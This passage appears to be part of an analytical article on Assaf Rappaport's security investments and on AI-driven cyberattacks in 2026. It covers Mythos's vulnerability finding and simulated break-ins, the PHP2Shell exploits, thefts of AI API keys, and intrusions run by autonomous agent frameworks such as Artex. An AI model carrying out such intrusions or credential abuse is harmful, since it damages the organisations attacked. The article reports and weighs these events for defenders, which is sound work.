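Rappaport has also invested in other companies that use AI for defence or protect people online. In June 2026 a New York startup called A announced that it had raised $37 million from the venture firms Lightspeed and Cyberstarts and several individuals, including Rappaport. He supplied only part of that sum, contrary to what the headline of Lazarus's article suggests, and the article doesn't give his share.

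A's software continuously attacks its customers' systems, finds the paths a real intruder could take and helps close them. This is close to what Red does, so Rappaport owns part of a company that could compete with his own product. He may think the market has room for both. Personal ties may have helped too, since Cyberstarts was also Wiz's first investor.

In Lazarus's article, A's chief executive, Yossi Torati, predicts "a meltdown in the industry" now that amateurs can do what only governments once could. Guru Chahal, a partner at Lightspeed, says that companies have minutes between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. Lazarus doesn't quote Rappaport on either of these dramatic claims. One of A's own trials fits awkwardly with Chahal's claim, because the software found 1.2 million sensitive customer records, some with Social Security numbers, that had been exposed for seven years without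 the company noticing. Someone may have taken them undetected. But if nobody did, plenty of weaknesses must still go unexploited for far longer than a few minutes, and attackers with AI are likely to find more of them.

In September he joined a $40 million investment in Guardio, an Israeli company that sells online protection to consumers. Existing investors led the round, which valued the company at $1.1 billion, according to Halperin's Hebrew article *אסף רפפורט בפנים* (2026). Guardio's customers are home users with no security team to speed up or cloud to map, so the investment has little to do with his argument for Wiz.

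Both are small parts of a large portfolio. According to CTech, Rappaport had backed 37 startups by mid-July 2026, ten of them in the first half of that year. He clearly expects AI to create a lot of business, in security and elsewhere, but an investor with so many holdings doesn't need to be sure that any one company is right about the threat.

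## AI-found flaws and automated attacks in 2026, and how other security leaders see them

Rappaport published his six-month post around the start of September 2026, just before AI-enabled attacks became common. Researchers and government agencies have since documented enough of them to check his claims. Attackers now work faster and at a larger scale, but so far they have mostly relied on old weaknesses.

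### Mythos and the flood of reported flaws

In April 2026 a new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, alarmed security agencies. According to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ, Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems. Anthropic said the model could also turn a zero-day into a working exploit by itself.

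The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later version of Mythos on two practice networks. The model completed the first, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, in six of ten attempts, and the second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. So Mythos could find flaws and also carry out a whole break-in, at least in a simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in three of ten attempts, which suggests that Anthropic's lead was modest. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argued that Mythos belonged to a class of tools that would probably spread.

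After a flaw is found, somebody has to confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reports that Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the security company Corridor, warned in March that AI companies were sitting on thousands of bugs they couldn't verify or patch. David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, told the Israeli news site Ynet in November that reports of flaws in Microsoft's software had risen about ninefold since March. He said Apple and Google had seen similar trends.

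Weston's figure is good evidence that AI has made flaws easier to find. It doesn't measure attacks, since people who report a flaw to Microsoft generally want it fixed. Some of the rise may also be duplicate reports, because several people using the same model can easily find the same bug.

Attackers were slower to show results. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (July 2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud described the first known zero-day exploit built entirely with AI. Google got the flaw patched before the attackers could launch their campaign. Even in early November, experts had not seen exploitation of flaws rise in line with their discovery, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

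### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a group of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and every site that runs on WordPress. An attacker could use them to take over a server or read parts of its memory, which may contain passwords and keys. When a request failed partway through, PHP sometimes left damaged data behind, and a later request could pick it up. The fault was in PHP itself, so a website was at risk even if its own code had no flaws.

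The underlying mistakes had existed for decades but had done little harm, because an attacker had to chain several together and adapt the attack to each target. In *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account of the research, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) place this at the edge of what human researchers could achieve. Using the most capable AI models available, they built working exploits for several applications in hours. They share credit with OpenAI, the security firm Calif and PHP's own team. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that the proof that the flaws were exploitable came from an August audit that OpenAI paid for.

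AI's main contribution was to make an old weakness exploitable. Security teams have reasonably postponed work on flaws that almost nobody could exploit, but PHP2Shell makes doing so riskier.

Defenders had about two months between the flaw's discovery in August and PHP's release of a fix on 21 October. Cloudflare, Amazon, Microsoft and others used some of that time to prepare protection for customers who couldn't install the fix immediately. But every company that prepares a defence in advance has to know something about the flaw, and details leaked before the planned release. Amazon's decoy servers, set up to attract attackers, recorded an attempted attack on 17 October.

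Amazon doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently, perhaps with a similar model. OpenAI says frontier AI found the problem before attackers did, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*. That fits the known dates, but the head start was short.

Releasing the fix started a race, because attackers can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. New exploit code appeared within hours. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by late that evening. Many companies give themselves seven or 30 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing machines. Riley reports that Amazon argued these deadlines should now be measured in hours.

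Attempts take little effort, however, and the early ones seem to have achieved very little. By 22 October, Defiant, whose firewall protects more than five million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and confirmed no break-ins. Five days later, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's follow-up, that there were no successful attempts in Wiz's data. A publicly available attack kit had failed against Wiz's decoys. The danger was still real, because some of Wiz's partners had privately built exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

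Wiz also found that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% within days, while the number of affected organisations fell by only about 48%. An organisation that fixes 99 of its 100 vulnerable machines still counts as affected, and an attacker may need only the remaining one. Some machines ran versions of PHP too old to receive an official fix.

The day after Wiz's follow-up, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government. This doesn't necessarily contradict Wiz, which was looking at cloud machines and its own decoys and could easily have missed attacks on firewalls elsewhere.

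Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. It's hard to tell from the number of break-ins, because a low number could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that enough people patched in time.

Rappaport didn't write either Wiz post, and he doesn't appear to have commented publicly on PHP2Shell, though he may have done so in a talk or on social media. The episode supports his case that defenders need AI, since researchers using AI found the problem and started the repair. But much of the later work was ordinary coordination and patching, and the details leaked during the coordination.

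### "Black October" and attacks by AI agents

While companies were patching PHP, intruders were breaking into firms that host AI software and tools for developers. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine such firms that had disclosed incidents during the month, and added three more by 3 November, including Nvidia's Brev. One of the nine, Zeabur, is closing because of its incident. (Irei uses "Black October" more broadly, for PHP2Shell and other AI-discovered flaws as well.)

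The intruders were mainly looking for keys that give access to AI models. Using a powerful model costs money, so a thief can run up a bill on someone else's account or sell the access. Wiz traced two stolen company keys. The thief tested both within 30 minutes of the theft, then made a few calls each day to check that they still worked. After about four days, somebody used one of them to make roughly 800,000 calls in 30 hours.

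That timeline only partly supports the claim about speed. Half an hour is very little warning, but a company that replaced its key by hand the next day would still have avoided nearly all of the misuse. It was harder to know that the key had been stolen, because the theft happened at a supplier.

Wiz calls these agentic attacks, meaning intrusions in which AI agents do much of the work. In October the evidence that agents had done so was fairly thin. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of an "agent swarm", but most of the firms were still investigating, and ordinary scripts could have done the key testing that Wiz observed. No single flaw or supplier connected the incidents. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning blamed stolen credentials, Railway suspected its build system, and Warp pointed to an outside vendor.

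The evidence was much better by 23 November, when *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) described the tools behind many of the newer intrusions. These frameworks let an AI model operate hacking software by itself. Security teams originally wanted them for authorised tests. The best known, Artex, is open source and has hundreds of variants.

Wiz recognised the tools partly by the names the agents gave to things they created on victims' systems, which included labels such as "pentest" and rising task numbers. These labels are decent evidence that somebody used such a framework, but they don't show how closely a person was directing it, and an attacker could remove them. Wiz got stronger evidence because attackers were careless. Artex used to leave its control panel open to the internet by default, and in one case Wiz obtained an operator's leaked logs and could study the attack from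 both the attacker's and the victim's side.

Working out who was responsible is harder. Wiz linked one campaign to activity at more than a dozen organisations, but only "at varying confidence", and many of the attempts failed. It also warns against treating Artex attacks as one campaign, because they come from unrelated operators. In one successful intrusion, the attacker used stolen credentials to access a company's private code, then moved into its cloud systems, collecting more credentials on the way.

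McCarthy and Ramati report "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind. Companies had disclosed another 20 related incidents in about three weeks, and requests to Wiz's incident responders had tripled. Neither figure is an exact count of AI attacks, because a request for help is not a confirmed attack and companies may be quicker to see a connection once a trend has a name. Wiz also sells the detection tools that its post recommends. But the FBI has also warned that both criminals and state-sponsored hackers use Artex, which gives the report some support from outside the company.

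These are the researchers' findings, and Rappaport doesn't appear to have commented on them either.

### Who gains more, and for how long

Kevin Mandia, who founded the incident response firm Mandiant and now runs the AI security company Armadin, expects attackers to gain more at first. "It's a perfect storm for offense over the next year or two," he told Otto in March 2026. One attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and he thinks speed makes that imbalance worse. Stamos expected the upheaval to last at least two to three years, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, also forecast two to three years of disruption.

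Stamos said AI was already finding flaws at an exponential rate but was not yet turning them into sophisticated exploits on demand. He thought that might take another six months or a year. He seems to have been roughly right, since Wiz's researchers built their PHP exploits about seven months later. His greater worry was that freely available Chinese models would give every 19-year-old in St Petersburg the same ability. PHP2Shell is not evidence of that, because Wiz's researchers were experts with excellent tools.

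Ami Luttwak, Rappaport's co-founder, is more hopeful about the long run. In June he told Globes that AI had started an arms race in which every new capability would serve both sides, but that systems would eventually be more secure, though he did not say when. Until then, he said, organisations that respond slowly are in trouble, because they used to have about a month to repair a critical flaw and attackers now work out how to exploit one within hours. The PHP episode supports his claim about attackers' speed.

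His long-term optimism has some support. Everyone who installs the fix for a flaw is safe from that flaw, and developers can use the same models to check new code before they release it. The main difficulty is the software already in use. Stamos thinks the industry may need to rebuild much of its basic software, because each new generation of models could find hundreds more flaws in it, and he says nobody is doing so.

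Weston, at Microsoft, told Ynet that attackers are getting the same productivity boost from AI that programmers got, and are using it to set up what amount to attack factories. He also argues that AI can close defenders' long-standing gap with attackers, but that defenders still need people to supervise it.

DeSouza goes furthest, writing in July that AI was giving defenders a "decisive" advantage because they know their own systems and an intruder doesn't. His example is Morgan Stanley, which he says went from detecting threats in 45 minutes to dealing with them in 90 seconds or less. He calls this a 99.9% reduction in detection time, but a drop from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is about 97%, so the figures may measure different things.

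In July, right after writing that "with AI agents, attacks are accelerating at machine speed", Rappaport repeated a figure from his keynote, the fall in handover time from eight hours to 22 seconds. The figure comes from Google's own incident data, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains it without mentioning AI. The median fell between 2022 and 2025 because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, which leaves almost nothing to hand over.

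Kutscher, who leads Google's Mandiant consultants, also writes that they don't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The 22-second figure is therefore much better evidence about how criminals cooperate than about AI agents. Defenders also wouldn't gain much by reacting a second faster than that. Kutscher advises taking the first alarm seriously even if it looks minor. Many companies miss it altogether. In the same data, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before.

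By another of Kutscher's figures, the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was an estimated minus seven days in 2025, so attackers were on average using flaws a week before a fix came out. A company's agents can't prevent those early attacks by patching faster, because there is no patch to install yet.

Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) disagrees with deSouza about whether AI currently helps attackers or defenders more. In September he argued that AI suits attackers better because an attack has a clear sign of success, such as malware that reports back to its operator, and software can keep trying until it gets one. Defenders have no such signal, and they work on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way" (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help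 cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

DeSouza's point about context is sound, but it answers only part of this, because an agent that knows where every server is can still misjudge which ones the business can do without. In April, DeSouza himself described the goal as an "AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans", according to CRN's *5 Big Google Cloud Security And Wiz Announcements At Next 2026* (2026). He and Chismon differ mainly on how much an agent should do before a person checks it. Chismon would start with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports, and then judge each further use by how much damage it could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

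Rappaport's view is closest to deSouza's. He also relies on the defender's knowledge of its own systems, and he promotes agents that Chismon would probably not yet trust with every kind of repair. But Rappaport doesn't appear to have forecast whether attackers or defenders will gain more, or for how long.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

In a post by Chismon and two colleagues on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post at length. The agency said attackers had combined the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, and were working faster, searching more thoroughly and spending less. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and organisations could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen by following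 established good practice.

This closely matches what Wiz observed. McCarthy and Ramati describe noisy agents that try stolen keys, guess passwords and test every way in, and say Wiz's ordinary detection rules caught the agents. The NCSC also calls the attacks easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be quieter.

Rappaport's posts describe threats as increasingly sophisticated, but the attacks of autumn 2026 were mostly crude. They succeeded because software can try thousands of crude methods without pausing. His claims about speed and scale are better supported, and the NCSC says much the same.

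The standard for "good practice" is changing, so the term should not be too reassuring. Patching a critical flaw within 30 days used to be respectable. Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in April that the time available was going from days to minutes. An organisation that still does what it did in 2024 may therefore no longer be following good practice. PHP2Shell is also a partial exception to the agency's rule, because attackers had an exploit to try for several days while no public patch was available.

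A week after its November post, the NCSC sounded more worried in a second one. Two AI models had just solved the hardest practice network AISI had built, which contained no planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". The two posts are compatible because the first describes what criminals had been doing and the second describes what the best models can now do. In December the NCSC advised patching within hours and exposing fewer systems to the internet. Reducing exposure helps even against flaws that nobody has found yet.
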